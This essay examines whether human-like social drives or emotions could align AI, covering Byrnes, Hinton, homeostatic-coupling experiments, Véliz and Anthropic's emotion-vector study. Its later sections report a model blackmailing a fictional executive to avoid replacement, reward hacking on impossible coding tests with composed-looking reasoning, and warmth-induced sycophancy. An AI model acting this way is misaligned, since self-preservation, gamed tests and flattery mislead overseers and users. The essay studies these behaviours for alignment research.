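If social instincts keep people from being ruthless, engineers might try to build something similar into machines. Byrnes explores this idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). He assumes that someone has built an AI that learns roughly as a human brain does, and asks what its programmers should reward. He takes two ideas from his own theory of human motivation, which is still a sketch of how the brain might work.

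He calls the first "Sympathy Reward". A person finds it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering, so she wants her friends to be happy. "Approval Reward" is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about her, and it makes her want her friends to like and admire her. In time she imagines what they would think even when they aren't there, and takes pride in being honest or keeping a promise that nobody would know she had broken. Byrnes thinks people also have hostile versions of both, which make them enjoy an enemy's pain or want to pick a fight, and he would leave these out of a machine.

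Sympathy alone could be disastrous in a very powerful machine. If the machine cared only about how people felt, its best plan might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. The father with dementia would never be frightened again, but he would also never have another conversation with his daughter. The machine might even kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible.

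Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) give a less extreme example in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, which argues that machines need empathy to make moral decisions. An AI calculates that population growth gives humanity a 60 per cent chance of extinction, so it releases a virus that sterilises half of the people who catch it. They present this as cold logic, but a machine with strong sympathy might do the same, because extinction would be much worse for people than infertility. Most people would object that nobody had consented, and sympathy with people's feelings doesn't guarantee respect for their choices.

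Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would supply this respect. Someone who takes pride in being considerate won't drug her friends to cheer them up, even if it would work. But the two rewards would have to be in balance. If sympathy were too strong, the machine would still pursue bliss above all else, and if it were too weak, it would do nothing. Byrnes thinks some range of strengths in between should work, but he doesn't know what it is.

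### Who counts, and who is watching

Byrnes also worries about the machine's "moral circle", the set of beings whose feelings count for it. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks human sympathy responds to cues such as faces and voices, and that experience and culture settle many of the harder cases. He leans towards giving machines sympathy for people only, and expects animals to do well because most people want them to when it costs nothing. But treating farm animals well costs something, so they would be treated roughly as they are now.

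Byrnes's other main worry concerns power. People may be honest partly because they could get caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he often pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be able to lie with no chance of getting caught. If it wanted approval, it could even brainwash people into adoring it.

He replies to himself that people also care about the approval of those they could never deceive or manipulate, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. He notices that he dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he cares about being honest, not just being liked. He thinks motives like this can survive great inequalities of power, but only if they develop in the right way. He suspects that his own grew out of an early dislike of feeling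 confused.

This plausibly describes some people, but introspection is weak evidence here. Byrnes has never had the power of a superintelligence, and people who gain great power over others often treat them worse. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving prime minister, as someone who stayed "sane and humble", but Lee's power was not absolute.

The machine might not need to feel sympathy for this to work. Programmers could let it watch many videos of people, find the parts of its internal model that represent human emotions, and connect those parts to its rewards. Byrnes currently prefers this to giving the machine its own emotions, though he isn't sure the machine could develop the right kind of pride without them.

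### Hinton's maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said that developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts. He thinks a mother and her baby are the only good example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI, but thought researchers should work on it.

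He repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026, where BetaKit quoted him as saying that "we need to make them care more about us than they do about themselves". He added that only AIs like this could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal the best he could do so far. In October he made the same comparison at a festival in Tenerife, and suggested that the commitment should last even if the AI could rewrite its own program. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first.

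At the Las Vegas conference, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with how Hinton framed the problem and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to make their own decisions. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He said Hinton's idea was a simplified version of one he himself had defended for years, in which engineers build AI so that it can only pursue the goals people give it, within fixed limits. Those limits would include obedience to humans and empathy, and would work as instincts do in animals.

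Li's criticism seems right about what life with such a machine would be like. A baby can influence what its mother does but has no say in decisions such as where the family lives. Hinton wants AI to help people realise their "full but rather limited potential", but even a loving mother might overrule her child about what that potential is. Mothers also tend to favour their own children, so a machine with maternal feelings for one country's citizens might be dangerous to everyone else. But Li's criticism doesn't explain how people could keep control of something much more intelligent than they are. LeCun proposes building in obedience, but Byrnes has argued that LeCun's design doesn't specify how to make a machine pursue the intended goals.

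### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers have tried to build a simple kind of empathy. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that giving machines only cognitive empathy, or teaching them to act sympathetically, promotes sociopathic behaviour. They want machines to be vulnerable, so that harm to others can affect the machines too. Their co-author Damasio, who studied Elliot, had earlier suggested with Kingson Man that a machine could monitor certain internal variables as a measure of its "health" and try to keep them in balance (Crable, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*).

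In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested a version of this idea in three small simulated worlds. In the simplest, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to its partner, which has none. Each agent has either high or low energy, and an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step unless it gets food. The first agent learns to reduce its "drive", which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low.

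In some versions, the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Suppose the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food reduces the partner's drive by about 2.94, which lowers the agent's total by 1.47. Eating the food is worth only about 0.29 to the agent, because it just protects against a 10 per cent chance of losing energy. An agent that looks one step ahead should therefore pass the food, though it would gain nothing by doing so without the added term.

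Agents whose drive included their partner's energy learned to share food, and kept both alive for a long time. Those that could see their partner's energy, but whose drive didn't include it, rarely helped. Agents that could see their partner's energy and also had it in their drive passed food most often when their partner needed it. In another experiment, the agent had to work out its partner's energy from outward "expressions", which it learned to read by studying its own. Pairs survived for about 350 steps on average if the agent only read the expressions, and for more than 2,000 if its partner's condition also affected its drive.

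Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller version by hand to see what caused the helping. The agent stopped helping when he cut the link between its partner's distress and its own state, and also when it received false information about its partner's energy. When staying alive and moving used more energy, the agent failed to rescue its partner at any strength of link he tried.

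These experiments don't show that machines need to feel anything. Sanyal says his result isn't evidence of empathy, and notes that without the link, nothing about the partner could affect the agent's choice, so the agent was bound to ignore what it saw. The 0.5 in Yoshida and Man's formula serves the same purpose as the weight the farmer gave to her neighbour's bees. A designer could give a machine that weight without making it vulnerable.

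Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, did roughly that. Their agents don't share each other's states at all. Each predicts what the other will do and chooses its move using a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

value of a move = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × other player's points

The agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that agent got nothing and the other got 5. Pairs with λ at 0 almost never cooperated, even when they learned to predict each other better. Pairs with λ at 0.6 both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

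But an agent with λ at 0.6 could not protect itself against a selfish one. Even if it predicted with certainty that the other would defect, it valued cooperating at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting at only 1, so it kept cooperating and finished almost 5 points behind in every round. Better predictions would not have helped, because it already predicted the defection. It needed something like resentment, or at least a rule for reducing its concern when the other player took advantage of it.

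Making machines vulnerable also carries risks that a simple weight does not. A machine with its own "health" to protect might harm people to protect it. It could also stop noticing others' suffering to reduce its own distress, as people sometimes do. And if the machine ever felt its vulnerability, it might suffer. *Artificial consciousness* mentions a proposal to halt research into conscious machines until 2050 because of this risk, but also discusses whether designers could create consciousness without suffering.

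### Roles, answers and character

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects, rather than maximise the satisfaction of human preferences. A good interpreter, for example, translates an insult accurately even if everyone would be happier with a compliment. A machine could do this without sympathising with either speaker. The approach works best for familiar roles, and people have little experience of what to expect from a machine that can do almost every job at once. A capable machine would also need some reason to stay within its role.

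Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, would rather not build powerful agents at all. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world and answer questions about it, without goals of its own. It would give probabilities and allow for several competing theories. People could also use it to check other AIs. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and the system would block the action if that chance was too high. If this worked, the Scientist AI would need no social feelings, because it would have no goal that made deceiving people worthwhile. But people would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Companies also want AI that does things, and someone could connect the Scientist AI to a program that acts on its answers.

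Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has chosen to build agents and try to give them a good character. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. One reason is that a model may learn more from a rule than Anthropic intends. If Claude always had to recommend professional help when someone was upset, even when this wasn't useful to them, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic's approach is close to what Byrnes's critics hope for, a character that guides whatever the model learns later.

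Giving a model a good character may be harder than giving it a bad one. Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, found that chatbots easily took on callous and manipulative personalities when she prompted them to. Prompting them to be very kind made them only "kind of neutral", according to Crable. Lulla tested temporary roles, so her results don't show that lasting character training fails. Anthropic's constitution supplements character with a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other values, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it.

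## Whether a machine without feelings can judge well

Anthropic's constitution leaves a great deal to Claude's judgement. This makes sense only if a machine can judge well, and some philosophers doubt that a machine without feelings can. In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that a machine that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons, however well it behaves.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity and stand up for the weak, or insult and betray people, without feeling empathy, guilt or pain. Véliz accepts that such a creature could do good and harm, since even a hurricane can do harm, but she denies that it could be a moral agent, meaning someone who acts for moral reasons and can answer for their actions. She thinks algorithms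 are similar to moral zombies, because they already help decide who gets a job or goes to jail, and there is not enough evidence that they feel anything.

Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons, because no reason matters to it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
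4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

For example, a robot might see someone struggling with heavy shopping and offer to carry it. Véliz says that the person's struggle is not a reason for the robot, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. An AI's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps each with a number for how much it counts. The weight the farmer gave to her neighbour's losses was a number like this, but on this view a machine with the same number could not care about the neighbour, although the farmer could.

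People can imagine kinds of pain they haven't felt. Someone who has never given birth can imagine labour from other pains she has had, but a being that had never felt anything would have no experience to draw on. When people think of hurting someone, they remember what pain is like and may flinch at the thought, and Véliz thinks this guides what they do.

She calls her view Humean, so a Kantian would reject the second and third steps. But Kant's own examples give little support to the idea that a machine without feelings can judge well, because the philanthropist who helps people after grief has extinguished his sympathy still knows what suffering is like.

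Psychopaths may seem like a problem for the argument, since they can feel pain and still don't care about other people. Véliz replies that moral agency requires feeling, but may also require emotions like guilt and compassion.

### Right answers without felt understanding

Understanding pain could mean knowing what it feels like, or knowing what causes it, how bad it is and what relieves it. A judge who has been blind from birth can rule correctly that a driver went through a red light. She doesn't know what red looks like, but she knows what it means at a junction and can tell which witnesses to believe. A machine might similarly learn from patients' descriptions that kidney stones usually hurt more than a sprained wrist, and that a man who can't speak may show pain by guarding his side.

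Véliz could answer that this comparison leaves out how pain feels, which is what makes pain matter. Red matters at a junction only because there is a rule about it, and another colour would have worked as well. A machine that doesn't know how pain feels doesn't really know why people shouldn't cause it. This is a fair reply, but the machine could still reach the right verdict without grasping the reason for it.

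She also expects the verdicts to be worse, for much the same reason Russell distrusts fixed objectives. A machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and an exception for vaccines wouldn't help with the next unforeseen case.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody could persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. One of her examples was software that finds poor and vulnerable people who might pay for a nearly worthless degree, and that can't consider whether this is right. This is a better objection to algorithms that follow a list of rules than to language models, which learn from an enormous range of human writing.

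*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which someone asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 how to keep young, lower-income players hooked on a game with gambling-like features. In its reasoning, the model described the players as vulnerable and listed the ways the plan would exploit them, and it refused to help. Véliz could say that the model had only learned to write like someone with a conscience. Even so, its judgment was good, and nobody had to anticipate this particular game for the model to reach it.

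Researchers can test whether machines judge unfamiliar cases worse than people do. Human experience doesn't guarantee good judgement in such cases, since people can misjudge others by imagining themselves in their place.

### Judging well and being answerable

Being good at judging is different from being answerable. Suppose a care home uses a program to check residents' prescriptions, and it catches more dangerous combinations than the nurses do. One night it misses one and a resident dies. His family will want someone to explain what happened, apologise and perhaps lose a job. The program can't give them this, even though it usually judges better than the nurses. A careless nurse is fully answerable for her mistakes even though she judges badly.

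Véliz is more worried about accountability. If people start to blame algorithms, she argues, those who design, buy and supervise them will escape blame and become reckless. Locking a robot in a cell wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for what their machines do, but it isn't evidence that the machines judge badly, since it would apply equally to a machine that was almost always right.

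### How far machines resemble psychopaths

Elina Nerantzi examines the popular claim that AIs are psychopaths. She argues that AIs and psychopaths both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but are good at finding ways to achieve their goals. She compares AI designed as a rational agent with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not especially impulsive, and who may do well in careers like finance.

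Machines and people with psychopathy can both imitate feelings they don't have. A customer service chatbot can detect that someone is angry and reply soothingly. Jack Abbott, a convicted criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination".

Nerantzi doesn't mean the comparison literally, and she concedes several differences. Psychopaths are conscious human beings who can feel pleasure and pain, and there is not enough evidence that any AI can. People can choose and reconsider their goals, while an AI of this kind selects actions to achieve goals it has been given. Psychopaths also lack guilt because a capacity humans normally have is impaired in them, while a machine that can't feel anything never had that capacity.

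She still describes both the psychopath and the machine as calculating their own interests, which fits the psychopath better, since a machine's goal need not be selfish. Resembling a psychopath is also not strong evidence of bad moral judgement, because studies have found only small differences between psychopaths' judgements and other people's. The resemblance is more worrying as a sign of how a machine might act, since a psychopath may know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

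Nerantzi uses the comparison mainly to ask who can be responsible for a crime. Some philosophers think psychopaths are not responsible, because people need emotions to respond to moral reasons. Others follow Thomas Scanlon, who argued that a person who can't see why injuring someone counts against an action is still taking the view that it doesn't. On this account, people can blame that person for that view.

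Most writers on AI say that machines can't be responsible, partly because they lack moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that this is hard to reconcile with the law, which generally holds psychopaths responsible. Anyone who excuses a machine because it lacks guilt should count the same lack in a psychopath's favour, or give another reason for treating the two differently, such as the machine's inability to suffer when punished.

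She doesn't resolve this, but she thinks the answer depends partly on whether criminal law is meant to state the truth about who deserves blame or to help people live together. Neither purpose has much to do with how often an agent reaches the right verdict.

### Looking for emotions in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains patterns that correspond to emotion concepts, and that changing these patterns changes what the model does. This makes it too simple to treat the model as having nothing like emotion inside it, as the arguments above mostly do.

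A language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates as it processes the text. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers for each of 171 emotion words, as follows:

1. They asked the model to write stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the word for it or any direct synonym. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, making 1,200 per emotion.
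2. They recorded the model's activations on these stories and averaged them for each emotion. They ignored the start of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left whatever was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed patterns that also explained much of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each word is an "emotion vector". Suppose the activations consisted of two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 in stories about desperation and 3 and 2 across all the stories. Before the last step, the "desperate" vector would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0). The further a new text moves the activations in this direction, the more active the vector is.

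The vectors seem to track what a situation means as well as the words in it. In one test, a user cheerfully said that he had taken Tylenol, his pain was gone, and he wanted help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, but kept the user's tone just as happy, the "terrified" vector became more active.

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers "steered" the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of a vector from its activations while it was working. In the example with two numbers, adding half of the "desperate" vector would change activations of 4 and 1 into 5 and 1. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5 per cent of the activations' usual size.

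### What the model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the model's preferences by asking it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

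Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read only half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an option's chance of winning an even contest from 50 to about 77 per cent, and a 303-point loss would lower it to about 15 per cent.

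The same pattern held across the 35 vectors they tested. The more strongly a vector was associated with preferred activities in the first experiment, the more adding it raised scores. This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's stated preferences, though the steering was heavy, at half the usual size of the activations. The result also doesn't show that the model enjoys anything. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity may work like putting the word "delightful" in front of it.

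### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The next experiments tested the model's behavior. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI was about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues counted how often the model tried to blackmail Kyle.

They also gave it programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than was realistic. The numbers in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula could pass them but would give wrong answers for many other lists. Passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

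| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly reduced and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly increased. In one example without steering, the vector became more active each time the model's code failed the tests and less active once the model had found a way to cheat.

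These rates don't measure how often Claude would blackmail someone in real life. The researchers used an early version of the model for the blackmail test because the finished one too often recognised that it was being tested. The 22 per cent rate comes from a single scenario, although Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives it as the rate across several. Comparing steered and unsteered runs is more informative than any single rate.

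Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions did not always make the model behave worse. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. *Reducing* the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so nervousness may have been restraining the model, much as Damasio thought a bad feeling about a risky choice restrains people.

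Steering seems to have changed the model's conduct in some cases and its judgement in others. When steered to be less "calm", the model wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL", and in the programming task it asked whether it was supposed to cheat. It correctly named what it was doing but did it anyway. When steered to be less "nervous", it argued that blackmail was ethically justified, so its stated judgement had changed too.

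An observer may not be able to see these states in what a model writes. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector during the adding task, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed. They suggest monitoring the vectors for signs of trouble. They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to hide them, without removing the states that caused the bad behaviour.

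### Kindness and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening a model's "calm" vector reduced both blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Strengthening the "happy" and "loving" vectors also increased sycophancy. Reducing these vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

In one test, a user claimed that her paintings predicted the future and said she was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget the misses, and suggested that she talk to someone about her anxiety. When steered toward "loving", it told her that her art connected past, present and future, and called it a gift. When steered strongly away from "calm", it swore at her and told her to see a psychiatrist immediately. The first answer was the best.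 The loving answer would have comforted her at first, but it encouraged the belief that was frightening her.

Training a model to sound warm can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and compared each with its original version.

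| Type of question | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.43 percentage points, after allowing for differences between models and tasks. This is less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, but still a large change given the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tasks.

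The increase was 11.9 points when the user also said he was sad, and 11 points when he said he believed a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing an "interesting response".

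Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but this accounted for little of the difference. Apart from the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge, they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable. Training for a new style also doesn't always make a model less accurate. The researchers also trained three of the original models to be cold and direct, and these versions had error rates ranging from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

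All five models date from 2024, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. The steering results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, point in the same direction, although adding a vector is very different from retraining a model.

"Warmth" in this experiment meant wording that makes a speaker seem friendly and well-intentioned, such as expressions of empathy and reassurance. The researchers didn't make the models care more about the user's welfare. A doctor who cared about a patient would correct a dangerous belief about heart attacks, even if it made the conversation less pleasant. The experiment is therefore a warning about machines that sound kind, but it doesn't show that caring about people makes judgement worse. It may also be relevant to Hinton's proposal, since a machine that only sounds motherly might be a poor substitute for one that cares about people as a mother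 cares about her child.

Emotion-like states seem able to both help and harm a model's judgement. Something like fear is useful if it makes the model take an overdose seriously, and something like nervousness may stop it from justifying blackmail. Desperation mostly led to cheating in these experiments, though it could be useful if it led the model to admit that a task was impossible. Calm improved the model's conduct under pressure but made it too agreeable with the painter, so no single setting was best for everything. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the manner of a trusted adviser, who is warm but still tells people when they are wrong.

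### Do these states count as emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" because they make the model behave like a person under the influence of an emotion. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross think even this is too strong a claim. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that emotions have two main functions. Emotions help us interpret situations, and they reorganise how we think and act in response, as when fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up her decisions. These changes last for a while and then fade.

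They accept the first function, that Claude detects what is emotionally significant in a conversation, but they object to identifying each emotion by one consistent pattern. Brain-imaging research has not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion, and the same emotion seems to involve different brain activity in different people and situations. They think a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like knowledge of what the word "afraid" means than a sign of fear.

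This objection isn't very strong. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the method would produce one pattern per emotion however much the individual cases varied. Goldenberg and Gross also say that an emotion doesn't need a biological body, and they allow that a whole group of people can have an emotion. If emotions can exist in such different forms, it isn't clear why a machine's must vary the way human brain activity does.

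Their second objection is better. They say that Claude's emotion vectors influence its output like any other feature of the context, without narrowing its attention, speeding up its decisions or changing its motivation for any length of time. The model runs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token, whether or not the "afraid" vector is active. Sofroniew and colleagues partly agree. They found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and found no lasting state belonging to the assistant. They suggest that the model may instead reconstruct the emotion from earlier text when needed.

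However, a model that runs a fixed sequence of calculations can still shift its attention from moment to moment, because what it attends to depends on its activations. In the steered adding task, the model stopped trying to write an honest function and started searching the tests for a weakness. It seems to have changed its approach, but one example can't show that its processing reorganised the way a person's does in fear. Researchers could test this by checking whether a steered model ignores information unrelated to the threat, or reasons for less time before it acts. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept lasting changes of this kind as evidence of emotion.

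Both sides think that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour. They disagree only about what else a state must do to count as a functional emotion. If it is enough for an internal state to affect behaviour as an emotion would, Claude has something close to a functional emotion in the experiments on blackmail and cheating. If the state must also reorganise the model's attention and motivation for a time, nobody has yet shown that Claude's states do this.

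### Why none of this shows that anything is felt

Representing emotions helps a model predict human writing, whether or not the model feels them. Desperate people write different things from calm people, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would make worse predictions. We would therefore expect to find emotion vectors even in a model that feels nothing, so finding them in this model is very weak evidence that it feels anything.

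The same vectors also respond to other people's emotions, such as when the model reads about a sad user or writes about a frightened character. If an active "sad" vector were enough for sadness, the model would be sad whenever a user told it that their dog had died. Sofroniew and colleagues found no separate set of vectors for the assistant's own emotions, though they can't rule out that one exists.

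Steering shows that these states help cause the model's behaviour, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a state can do that without being felt. The model's own reports are weak evidence too, because it learned from people how to describe feelings and was then trained further in how an assistant should talk. After that further training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that extravagant praise made it "a bit uncomfortable", whereas the version without that training had said it was flattered. The training changed what the model said, and could have done so whether or not the model felt any discomfort.

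These experiments also can't show that the model feels nothing. Véliz admits she can't prove algorithms have no experiences, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who says they do. She thinks machines might one day have desires and values of their own, perhaps if they had bodies like ours. Her argument would then no longer rule them out as moral agents, but being able to feel pain would not necessarily make a machine judge better.
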